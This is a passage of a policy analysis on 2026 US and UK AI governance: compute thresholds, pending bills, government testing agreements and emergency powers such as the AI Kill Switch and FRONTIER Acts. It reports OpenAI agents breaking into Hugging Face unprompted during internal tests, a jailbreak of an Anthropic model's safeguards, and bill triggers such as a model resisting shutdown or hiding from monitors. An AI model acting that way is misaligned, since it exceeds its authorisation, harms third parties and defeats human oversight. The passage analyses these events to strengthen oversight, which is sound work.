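If *C* is 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and *g* is 3, both invented for illustration, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations after one year. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which applies only above 10<sup>26</sup>, would not cover it. The lower threshold would cover such models for a little over three years. After that, the secretary would have to cut the threshold by about two-thirds every year to keep covering them.

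Each cut to the threshold would also bring in more harmless models and smaller developers. Companies would have good reason to lobby for a higher threshold instead, since more ordinary models cross any fixed threshold as training budgets rise. A yearly adjustment could therefore raise or lower the threshold.

The alternative is to define the danger itself. The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence to include AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, or to overthrow the federal government. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* reports that the campaign group ControlAI praised this definition because it doesn't depend on the technical details of a future system. Such a definition stays relevant as the technology changes, but nobody can safely test whether a model meets it by letting the model attempt these acts. In the same article, industry lobbyist Caleb Max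 warns that some executives could say they have already passed the bill's threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change which systems a law covers. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks. The bill they introduced covered systems that exceed human abilities across "most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A model as good as a person at many office tasks might meet only the first definition. The bill also needs its own definition of "superintelligence", because President Trump announced the week it was introduced that government documents would call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

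A bill drafted in advance would do better with two tests for which models it covers. It could cover any model above a computing threshold, plus any smaller model that government testers find to have an ability named in the bill. An agency could update the threshold within limits the legislature sets, as Winter and Bullock propose for reporting laws.

### The waiting bills after the November elections

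Before the elections, no AI safety bill had enough support to pass. In September, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress.

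Democrats then won both chambers. From January, they will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

This makes it much easier to get a bill debated, but not necessarily to make it law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Trump can veto whatever passes (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, Democrats would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

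The FRONTIER Act probably has the best chance of becoming law. It would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits from the largest AI developers, and it includes an emergency power to restrict a model. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan backed it when it was introduced in July. The original version would override state laws on AI development for three years. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The new version might please more Democrats but lose the Republican support it would need to survive a veto.

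Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A bill can remain pending in Congress for two years at most, while a British ministry can keep a draft for years. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists more than a dozen AI proposals that members could bring forward, and says that divided government leaves their scope and timing uncertain.

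The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Congress has, however, acted on two related subjects since the start of the month. On 1 December, the House voted 249–176 for an energy bill that makes large data centres pay for the extra electricity and infrastructure they need. The Senate had already passed the bill, so it went to Trump, who congratulated both parties, World Journal's *資料中心自負電力成本 跨黨派法案國會過關 將送川普簽署* reports. On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee was due to question the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, after a security scandal revived several bills to restrict chip exports.

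The chip bills may pass first because Congress could attach them to a must-pass bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects it to use the yearly defence bill, which Trump would have to sign to get his military spending. An advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65%. Sponsors of an emergency AI bill could work out beforehand which must-pass bill they might attach it to.

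### Whether ready drafts make better crisis laws

Drafting a law early shortens the lead time but does little to reduce the decision delay. The FRONTIER Act came out of a larger draft that Obernolte published in June (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its sponsors therefore had a text ready in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed adding rules on containing AI systems and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Ten House members from both parties also asked their leaders to speed up the pending bills. More than four months after its introduction, the FRONTIER Act has not passed. The British government passed its bill in six days because it had a majority and the main parties agreed that the emergency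 was real.

Critics of ready drafts worry more about what happens once everyone agrees. A sponsor can present a finished bill as the answer to whatever has just gone wrong, and frightened legislators may not check whether it is. Two current bills from Sen. Bernie Sanders offer some evidence for this. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), drafted by March 2026, would halt new data centres. His September bill would also pause advanced AI development, and his office presented it as a response to recent events.

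Legislators also reuse text from other bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn's AI bill includes a testing programme with the same name, department and 90-day deadline as Hawley and Blumenthal's. Her bill also has rules on political bias and on labelling AI-generated content, so a legislator who wanted only the testing would have to vote for those too. The New American, a conservative magazine that opposes the bill, complains about this breadth.

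A sponsor's support for a measure before the crisis is weak evidence of motive, because someone who correctly foresaw the danger would have the same record as someone looking for an excuse. It is more useful to check whether each clause of the bill would have prevented the incident, limited the damage or helped officials understand it. An incident-reporting clause passes that test for the Hugging Face break-in, but a three-year block on state laws does not. Whatever its other merits, the block can wait for an ordinary debate.

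Waiting until a crisis to draft a bill doesn't keep politics out of it. In 2008, the US Treasury wrote its financial rescue bill in days, and the first version barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. A published draft would have given opponents months to find that clause. Governments may need to keep some operational details secret, but they can publish an emergency AI bill's powers, limits and expiry terms, along with an assessment of who would bear the costs. The legislature could also hold a yearly hearing on the draft, so that ministers learn which clauses still divide the parties while there is time to rewrite them.

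## Agreeing on testing before a model exists

Even an agency with expert staff and a good law needs access to a model to test it, and before release only the developer can provide that access. A testing agreement settles the terms in advance, so testers can begin when a model is ready instead of waiting for lawyers to negotiate.

Negotiations take time because an unreleased model is one of a company's most valuable secrets. Government testers may bring secrets of their own, such as details of how a weapon works. Even the length of the testing period can be contentious. A draft of the order on voluntary testing that President Trump signed in June 2026 gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Companies pushed for 14, and the final figure was 30, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

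### What the two sides have to settle

| Term | What they must decide | What can go wrong if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Models and timing | Which models count, and how long testers get before release | The company hands over a model the day before launch |
| Safeguards | Whether testers get a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests | Tests measure the refusals and miss the ability underneath |
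| Internal use | Whether testing comes before the company's own staff and agents use the model | The model causes harm before any outsider has seen it |
| Secrecy | Who may see the model, and on whose computers it runs | A thief steals it from the government |
| Ownership | Who owns the results and the test questions | The company trains its next model on the questions, which spoils the test |
| Classified work | Which company staff may learn what the testers found | Testers find a danger and can't describe it to the people who could fix it |
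| Publication | What to publish, when, and who can object | Defenders never hear of a weakness, or attackers hear of it first |
| Bad results | Whom to tell, and whether the release waits | Everyone reads the report and the launch goes ahead |

Testers need access to the model both with and without its safeguards. A released model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing that version mostly shows how well the refusals work. It shows little about what someone could do after stealing the weights or finding a way around the refusals. The company therefore has to trust testers with the more dangerous version.

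Testing agreements can easily leave out internal use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's internal tests, and an agreement that guarantees testing only before public release could miss an incident like that.

### The American agreements

The first American agreements were memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's testing centre, announced them on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the centre's access to major new models before and after public release, and joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

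The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, the centre added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities and completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. A spokesperson described the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

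Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer was now taking part, but Meta was not among the five companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) does list Meta among the six signatories of the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary safety promises. That group overlaps with the five companies in the testing agreements.

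| Company | Testing agreement announced by May 2026 | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
| Google | Yes, through Google DeepMind | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes |

The centre can also test models from companies that have not signed an agreement, but only once the models are public. It assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the company published the weights in June 2026. The assessment could still help defenders, but it came too late to delay the release.

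The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second route. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order requires protections for secrecy and intellectual property, and rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

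The wording is weaker than the headlines suggested. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that hands over a model two days early has still taken part. The classified tests measure only cyber abilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology and never become a covered model. A company can ask about a model still under development, but it doesn't have to.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline. The order called for designing it with developers, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details on the day the White House was due to brief them. More than a month later the framework was still confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither side has to publish results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's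 chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

Outsiders know some of the agreements' terms. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't. The agreements also allow classified testing, and specialists from across government can take part. The announcements don't state how much notice a company must give, whether it must wait for a test before using a model internally, who owns the results, or what happens if the results are bad.

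The centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, after Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has very probably kept the agreements. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes it as the same division of the Commerce Department under a new name. The 2024 partnerships had already survived one renaming, and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that Trump's order doesn't require agencies to alter existing contracts. This is still an inference, because NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the job of making voluntary agreements but doesn't mention those it already had.

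It is less clear who will see the test results than who holds the agreements. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A company that agreed in May to share a model with technical staff at a standards agency may now wonder how quickly political appointees will see the findings.

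### Britain's institute and Claude Mythos Preview

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary access. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. At the Bletchley Park summit that month, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. Testing continued after the government renamed the institute in February 2025. Britain has since published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that are not legally binding and cover broad cooperation, including the use of AI in public services. The terms for testing a particular model are private, so outsiders can't tell how much notice the institute gets or what a company must do after a bad result.

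The institute's best-known early warning came from its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the institute had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

The improvement may be due to chance. If the two versions were equally able, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead almost one time in five. The three complete attacks do show that the model could complete the attack in the simulation. But the simulation had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could take over a well-protected company.

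Anthropic was still withholding the model from the public when Trump signed his order on 2 June, so the April result came at least a month before any general release. Anthropic could respond by keeping access restricted, and the British and American governments could warn the operators of important systems. Organisations with access to the model could use it to search their own software for flaws, but a hospital without access mostly had to wait for its software suppliers to find and fix them.

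Concern about Mythos, based only partly on the British tests, prompted the June order. The order told American agencies to make AI security tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and their fixes. It allowed 30 days for that work and 60 days for the testing framework. The government therefore needed until August to set up a testing process it could have negotiated before Mythos existed. Defenders had this much time because Anthropic chose to hold the model back, which the published terms would not have required it to do.

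### Flu contracts signed before a pandemic

Public health has a precedent for agreeing on terms before anyone knows what the danger will look like. In early 2007, Indonesia was refusing to share samples of H5N1 bird flu with the World Health Organization (WHO). It objected that drug companies could use the samples to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO member states worked on a solution for more than four years and adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

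Under the framework, countries share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and companies that receive them sign contracts with the WHO. A vaccine maker has to choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it makes or reserving at least 10% for the WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the WHO's flu laboratory network also together contribute $28 million a year towards preparedness.

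These contracts specify a percentage of future production rather than a particular vaccine, because nobody knows which virus will cause the next flu pandemic. An AI agreement could similarly cover "any model more capable than the company's best released one", which would still make sense after several generations of models.

The WHO estimates that the contracts have secured more than 400 million doses for a future pandemic. No flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether a company would ship a tenth of its vaccine abroad if its own government demanded every dose. The contracts cover only influenza. The WHO had no equivalent claim on COVID-19 vaccines, and rich countries bought most of the early supply. WHO members adopted a wider Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but left the terms for sharing samples and vaccines to a later annex.

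The precedent gives reason to think an agreement can be negotiated, but little evidence of how well it would work. It also shows that companies might sign a binding agreement to get something they need, in that case virus samples. AI developers need less from the government's testers, though they do get expert feedback, some of it based on classified knowledge. A government could give them more reason to sign by making an agreement a condition of selling to its agencies.

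### Where the agreements are weak

A company can refuse to join or can withdraw later, and it has the most reason to do so when it expects a bad result or is racing a rival. A notice period would reduce this risk. If withdrawing required six months' notice and every model already in training stayed covered, a company couldn't avoid a test by withdrawing the week before.

The government can damage the relationship too. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it had refused to loosen its model's limits on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement while fighting the government in court. This is modest evidence that technical cooperation can survive a serious political dispute, at least when the company wants to continue it.

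Suppose a company hands over a model the full 30 days before its trusted partners get it, and testing takes 20. Officials then have ten days to choose a response and begin it, or longer if the public release comes later. By comparison, the shelf version in the earlier worked example needed three months.

Testing may also be getting slower. Models increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and there is no standard way to test how safely they do it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator has to read every step to find serious mistakes the agent made along the way. Doing that for thousands of attempts in a month takes many people.

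CAISSI has limited capacity. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year. One director lost the job after four days in April, his replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST was filling in as of November. The centre had also stopped publishing its findings, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Some critics fear that reporting to the White House will lead officials to soften results that embarrass the industry. Others think it could bring the centre more money and attention. Either could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which unless the centre publishes its findings.

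**Consequences.** NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", which are enough for a minor flaw. For a serious one, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, wants the government to be able to block a release. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has asked for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release. A legal power to suspend a model would require legislation, but an agreement can commit a company to smaller steps, such as briefing the makers of vulnerable software within two days and delaying release for two weeks while they write a fix. These steps will be easier to negotiate before anyone knows whose model has failed, because no particular launch is at stake.

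### Whether the September promises repair them

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside a company for long periods, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This addresses the problem of short test periods, because embedded evaluators can study a model during training and before staff start using it, rather than waiting to receive it 30 days before launch.

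The companies can still limit what evaluators see and disregard their findings, as the Associated Press points out. They can also control what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment. A stronger pledge would let evaluators contact the government without the company's permission and require the company to publish its reasons if it ended their access early.

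Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. A reasonable answer is that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop, while government testers can use classified knowledge and warn a power company or an ally. The government testers cannot do their job if the embedded evaluators' findings stay inside the company, so the two groups need an agreement with each other as well as with the developer.

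The White House accord is broader and vaguer. Trump and the six companies signed it on 29 September, and it fits on a single page. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers:

1. controls during training and deployment that watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for models hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
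3. outside auditors who check the same thing independently;
4. a committee of independent board members who read the audits and make the company fix what they find.

The first layer improves on the testing agreements because it applies during training, when government testers may not have seen the model. But the findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers provides for warning the government or the people whose systems are at risk. The accord could therefore make a developer more careful without giving anyone else more time to prepare.

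It also has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. Officials have since met the signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A deadline doesn't make an auditor independent or competent. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, asks who will audit the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, Desai 2026). She has a commercial interest in stricter accreditation, but her question is a good one, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one if there is no common standard for passing.

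The accord may gain some force indirectly. Arnold & Porter observe that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If a model later caused damage, a victim's lawyer could ask why the developer had skipped an audit that its rivals carried out. The Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it might look into a company that ignored a public promise. Both routes are slow and begin after something has gone wrong.

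The government and the companies could fix more of this without waiting for Congress by putting the September promises into signed contracts, as the WHO did with vaccine makers. A contract could set a minimum test period that starts only when testers have working access, require notice before internal use, and name the office that receives the results. It should also bind any successor to that office, since the American centre has already changed its name twice.

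## Creating emergency powers to restrict or stop a model

A voluntary agreement gives the government no way to stop a company that wants to carry on after a test finds a serious danger. To do that, the government needs a *standing emergency authority*, a legal power already in force that an official may use once set conditions are met. The US government had no such power written for AI in June 2026, when it decided to restrict two of Anthropic's models. It used export-control law instead, which Congress wrote mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals.

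### What export controls did in June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

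The department had used a quick tool. An "is-informed" letter tells one company, in private, that it needs an export licence, and it takes effect without any public consultation. Officials had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This letter cited two legal grounds:

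- section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows a licence requirement when an item might reach a military-intelligence service in a country such as China or Russia.

Neither legal basis fit the order well. Users who access Fable over the internet never receive the model's weights, and the department's export bureau had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreign person. In *A Kill Switch for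 Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) still thought the legal basis plausible, though he doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. The government believed that somebody had found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could turn the model into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the method as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said this had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses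 that other public models could also find.

Outsiders couldn't settle the argument because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence at the time. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments had not reviewed it, because such letters don't require that, according to S&P Global (2026).

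On 26 June the department let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the department ended the whole restriction on 30 June. Access returned the next day. For the first two weeks, the order had barred some researchers who might have helped fix the weakness.

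The President's order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing, but the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, not peace treaty* argues that letters backed by criminal penalties make voluntary testing compulsory in practice. Kessler came close to agreeing when he told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

The improvised power was fast, since both models were off the same evening. But the officials could only restrict users by nationality, which had little to do with the danger they described. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

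### Other powers already in force

The government's other recent measure against Anthropic, the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation, doesn't stop a model either. It mainly affects who may supply the government. Lawfare explains that Congress wrote the underlying statute to deal with foreign adversaries' threats to government computer systems. A California judge temporarily blocked one designation, while an appeals court in Washington left a parallel one in place, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic's supply chain designation*.

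States can act on their own in two ways. First, governors can declare emergencies under laws written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and many of these laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that a declaration often lets a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. None of these powers was designed for software that runs in another state. Second, states can go to court. Eight states did so when they asked a judge to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. A court could issue a well-considered order, but probably not in the week of an emergency.

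The European Union has a more suitable power in Article 93 of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a dangerous model that a company uses only in its own tests would probably fall outside the Act.

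### Three American proposals

Two House bills would create emergency powers specifically for AI. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), discussed earlier, includes a power to suspend a model. In October the press obtained a third text, a draft known as AEGIS that Anthropic had circulated in Congress.

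The table's first two columns follow the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced. The third column draws on CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Its entries on coverage and penalties use Quartz's (2026) report to describe the policy framework that Anthropic published in June, which is the basis for the draft.

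| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Systems whose training computing would cost over $100 million, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before | Any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | June framework: models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
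| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred: the system resisted a shutdown, hid from monitoring or pursued a goal nobody intended, or its unintended conduct caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
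| Reporting deadline | 15 days after the company learns of an incident | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe one occurred, or 24 hours to the police if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours for an outside evaluator who finds an imminent risk |
| Review | The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and an appeals court within 60 days | A hearing at the department, then a court once the order is final | The judge decides before any order takes effect |
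| Largest penalty | $20 million a day for defying an order | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | June framework: fines tied to global revenue, rising for repeat violations |

Under the Kill Switch Act's revenue test, a company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this excludes every new model, because a model released in March earned nothing the year before. A court might read the phrase more broadly, and the department could rewrite the definition by regulation. But it would be better to settle the question before an emergency, and Congress could do so by counting all of a company's AI revenue.

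The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold would go out of date like any other, and officials couldn't correct it, because the bill lets them raise it but not lower it.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Only Anthropic's draft requires a judge's permission before a model can be halted. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal government work, compares this with existing law on dangerous workplaces and chemicals, and says that a power to halt a model needs a guard against abuse. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this defence at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and objects that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with the most advanced AI might be impossible to undo. He wants the model taken offline before the case is argued, and adds that workplace law already lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing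 from the employer.

A judge on call could probably answer a request within a day, so the delay may matter less than the burden of proof. The government might know little about a model beyond what it has heard from an evaluator the developer chose and paid. If officials had to prove from that evidence that a catastrophe was imminent, they might lose or never make the request. Charlie Bullock, a co-author of *Radical Optionality*, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

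The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to one cabinet member, the commerce secretary, who must consult a new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. The problem is that Howard Lutnick, who signed the June letter, could suspend a model even if the government's technical lead thought the danger was slight. One compromise would let the secretary stop a model for three days on a preliminary finding and require a judge to approve anything longer. The government could still act as quickly as it did in June, and someone outside the administration would see the evidence within the week.

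The bills also differ on whether officials may act before an incident occurs. The Kill Switch Act requires that an incident "has occurred", so a test showing that a model could black out a city would not be enough. But some of the incidents it covers are harmless, such as a model hiding an action from its monitors, so officials could still issue an order before any harm is done. The FRONTIER Act allows an order before any incident, but only for a very large risk.

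It is hard to prove, especially in a hurry, that an event that hasn't happened would probably injure more than 50 people. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, officials must apply them and attach a technical assessment to their finding, except when they issue a short provisional order. An agency could publish the methods now, which would take few resources and give companies a fair idea of what will get a model suspended. The June letter was based on a demonstration that the public never saw and that the company called trivial.

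### Steps short of a shutdown

Most dangers don't call for switching a model off entirely. If a jailbreak exposes hacking skills, the government might order the company to block requests about software flaws while everyone else carries on translating documents. The Kill Switch Act tells officials to consider a range of steps when they write the detailed rules:

- slowing the model down or giving it less computing power;
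- disabling one of its capabilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The FRONTIER Act similarly allows an order that covers only certain users, purposes or means of access, or applies only while a named safeguard is missing. Officials in June could have used either power to target the jailbreak instead of users' nationality.

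The step involving a backup is easy to overlook, but it may decide whether a minister is willing to use the power at all. A hospital that relies on a model to schedule operations could be in trouble an hour after the model stops. Officials who know this may hesitate for days while the company's customers telephone them. Under the Kill Switch Act, the department must consider the risk to essential services when it writes the rules. Asking those services beforehand whether and for how long they can manage without the model would help more.

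### How fast, with what review, and until when

A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why the danger requires immediate action. A Kill Switch order also takes effect immediately, and the company must carry it out "as soon as practicable". Both orders are fast enough for an emergency in which officials already know what has happened.

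Review is weaker under the Kill Switch Act. The company asks the same secretary who issued the order to reconsider it, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails automatically. The appeals court can then hear the case, but the bill sets no deadline for its ruling. The order also has no end date, so a nervous official could leave it in force for years to avoid blame if something goes wrong after it is lifted.

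The FRONTIER Act is much more careful about this. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. Congress gets a copy within three days. Every order must state what would count as the danger having passed, and the secretary must rescind the order once that happens. If the company asks for a hearing, the government has to show that the evidence supports the order.

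The timetable is tight, though. A company can wait 10 days before asking for a hearing, and the department then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving the secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses on day 45. The secretary can't repeat the provisional order on the same facts. Officials would need to start drafting the final order before the hearing ended.

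A larger gap in the FRONTIER Act is that courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a court may never review it. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so an identical one under the Act could end without a judge assessing the evidence. Allowing an ordinary court challenge after the first week would close this gap without delaying the order.

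The Cato Institute, writing about state governors, proposes that an emergency declaration lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days. Under that rule, the June suspension would have ended on the 26th unless Congress had voted for it. The rule would be a strong check, but legislatures are not always in session. Congress was out for weeks before the November elections, so an order issued in early October could have lapsed while the model was still just as dangerous. Judges are easier to reach during a recess, so it seems better to require court approval for the first order and a vote in Congress for long renewals.

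### Testing the proposals against the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. Nobody had asked them to attack another company, so an emergency power ought to cover events like this.

The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have covered the break-in that its sponsors cited when they introduced the bill. The bill applies to incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so it may meet neither condition. Anadolu Agency also describes the break-in as more a warning than an event that would have activated the law.

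A government lawyer could argue that the testing exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and agents that have reached another company's servers have left that environment. This reading is sensible, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers everything the agents did until the test ended. Congress could settle the matter by ending the exclusion once a system affects any computer outside the test. Congress would also have to cover models in internal use.

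The 15-day reporting deadline would still be too long. The attack lasted only days, so even if OpenAI had noticed it on the first day, it could have met the deadline by reporting more than a week after the attack ended. The government could still have learned from the incident by then, but it would have been too late to help stop it.

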